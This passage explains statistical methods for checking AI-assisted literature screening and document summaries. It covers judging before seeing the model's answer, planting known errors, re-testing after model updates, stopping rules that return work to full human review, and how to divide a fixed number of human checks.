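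### Letting people judge first

To limit automation bias, people can record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer.

In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) had two people and GPT-5 separately screen the full texts of 251 papers for three orthopaedic reviews. A senior colleague settled the disagreements. The two people disagreed with each other seven times, and GPT-5 matched the final decision in all seven. GPT-5 also correctly rejected three papers that the people had included. It made three mistakes, including two wrong exclusions, and the people caught them. Using GPT-5 cost less than $6 in total.

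Nobody checked the papers on which the two people and GPT-5 agreed, so if all three rejected a relevant study, the test counted that as a correct decision. GPT-5 had also screened the titles and abstracts beforehand, reducing more than 4,300 records to the 251 used in the test. Any relevant study it discarded at that stage could not appear in the test. The reported sensitivities of 93 to 100% therefore don't describe the whole screening process.

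Judging first takes the most time of these safeguards because the person has to do the whole task. The software can replace a second reader but can't make the first one faster. Some teams already have only one reader, and a model could look for that person's mistakes. Affengruber, Kleijnen and Gartlehner (2026) plan to test four tools in this role on decisions from two published reviews, as described in *Detecting false exclusions in single-reviewer literature screening by using AI tools*.

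To check summaries, a person could read the source for a small sample of cases and list the most important facts before opening the summary. Any listed fact missing from the summary is then easy to see. The Home Office's caseworkers do the reverse, using the summary to orient themselves before they read the transcript.

A team can also measure how much the machine's answer influences its reviewers by showing them the answer before they judge a random half of the items and after they judge the rest. Suppose they disagree with the machine on 5% of the items when they see its answer first and on 12% when they see it afterwards. With 200 items in each half, that gap would be too large to attribute to chance, and it would mean that seeing the answer first led reviewers to approve more than half of the errors they would otherwise have caught.

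### Planting errors

A team can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by adding known errors to some drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%, and also correct 60 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the drafts contained about 80 (60 ÷ 0.75), so about 20 remain. The interval around the 75% runs from about 60% to 86%, so anywhere from about 10 to 40 real errors could remain.

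Planting errors to see how many people catch is the method Kepler's astronomers used when they injected artificial planets. In both cases, the planted examples have to resemble the real ones. In the trial in a children's emergency department, clinicians caught most of the unsupported additions but missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. A hospital that planted only invented symptoms would therefore greatly overestimate how well its doctors caught wrong abbreviations. The team needs a separate test for omissions, in which it deletes an important fact and sees whether anyone asks for it.

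There is little recent evidence on planted errors in everyday checking. The closest study is the experiment with the wrong road signs, but its participants answered from memory and weren't looking for errors. A hospital that wanted a better estimate could plant errors in copies of old records, where they can't harm a patient. But the doctors would know they were being tested and would probably check more carefully than usual.

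### Changing the model

All these measurements apply to one version of the model with one set of instructions. Rubinstein and colleagues rightly took a new sample after adjusting their instructions, instead of relying on the 150 checks from the trial run.

Using a fixed version of a model keeps the error rate more stable, but a company can withdraw that version. OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January, according to Bot Mutiny. WIRED describes the Home Office's tools as built on GPT-4, while Open Rights Group names a later model, GPT-4o. If the retirement covers the Home Office's version, the results of the 203 checks will soon apply to a tool that no longer exists. Users of an open model can avoid a forced retirement by keeping a copy, but the error rate can still change when the texts do, for example because of a new form or a new group of claimants.

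After an update, a team can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 texts and check only the labels that changed. If 400 changed, people can check a random 200. Suppose the new label is right in 120 cases and the old one in 80. The update has corrected about 240 labels in the whole set and spoiled about 160, so about 80 more labels are now right. This comparison misses errors that both versions make, so the team also needs its earlier human-coded sample to estimate the total error rate. It should also check which groups the new mistakes affect, because an update that raises overall accuracy could still make one group's labels worse.

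### Limits that restore full review

An audit is useful only if a bad result leads to a change. The simplest way to ensure this is to set a limit in advance and return to full human review if the software exceeds it. CESAR, the Cochrane trial, has rules for dropping tools that perform badly, and the opioid review had a 10% limit.

The Home Office could have decided in April to go back to checking every summary if 17 or more of the first 100 it sampled failed. A sample would have that many failures about 2% of the time if the true failure rate were 10%, and about 90% of the time if it were 22%. The rule would rarely cause a false alarm and would probably have stopped the rollout early. The Home Office would have to apply it only once, at the hundredth check, because testing again after every new summary would produce more false alarms.

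Full review takes a lot of staff time, and an organisation that has already reassigned its reviewers may be unable to restore it. Judging by the pilot's figures, a caseworker took about 72 minutes to go through a transcript without a summary and 49 minutes with one. If a proper check means reading the transcript unaided, the Home Office would spend 72 minutes checking each summary to save 23 minutes. Returning to full review would in practice mean switching the tool off, which is probably one reason organisations are slow to set such limits.

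Sampling takes little time by comparison. At 72 minutes each, the 203 checks would have taken about 240 hours, while saving 23 minutes on each of 70,000 cases would free about 27,000 hours. The Home Office could check ten times as many summaries and still keep about 90% of the saving. If it sampled ten nationalities equally, it could then estimate the failure rate for each about as precisely as it now knows the overall rate. The pilot was too small to test whether outcomes differed between groups like these.

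### Spending 1,000 checks

In the example with 10,000 records, the filter kept 590 and discarded 9,410. Suppose the review team can do 1,000 human checks. Software also extracts the data from each included study, and the team will pool the results in a meta-analysis. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the checks.

| Checks | What people read | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 590 | Every record the filter kept | Reviewers reject a relevant study |
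| 200 | Discards that a second model would keep | Both models reject the same study |
| 100 | A random sample of the other discards | The filter loses a modest number of studies |
| 98 | The extracted data for each included study | The reader and the software make the same mistake |
| 12 | The most heavily weighted studies, read by a second person | Errors remain in the other 86 |

In the first 590 checks, the team removes the 495 irrelevant records and keeps 95 relevant studies. In the next 200, it looks for the five relevant studies that the filter missed. If the second model would keep three of them, the total rises to 98. If the team had instead read 200 random discards, it would probably have found none of the five. But if the two models make all the same mistakes, these 200 checks will recover none of them either.

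The other 9,210 discards still contain two relevant studies, and a random sample of 100 will almost certainly miss both. The team checks the sample to detect a much larger failure, and decides in advance to screen all the discards by hand if the sample contains even one relevant study. The chance of that is about 2% if the discards contain two relevant studies, about 66% if they contain 100, and about 96% if they contain 300.

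To check the extracted data, readers find the main figures in each paper before they see the software's version. A second person independently repeats this for the 12 studies with the most weight, because errors there would change the pooled result most. The team should calculate the weights only after the first check. Otherwise, a mistake such as entering a standard error as a standard deviation could give a small study far too much weight, and the opposite mistake could leave a large study out of the second check.

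These last 110 checks take most of the time. At 20 seconds each, the 890 abstracts take about five hours, while 110 papers at half an hour each take 55. A team with less time could check only the figures that enter the meta-analysis.

If the team only wanted to count the relevant records, it wouldn't need the extracted data or the second model. It could read the 590 kept records and use the other 410 checks on randomly chosen discards. Most likely none of those discards would be relevant, in which case the team could report a total between 95 and about 164.
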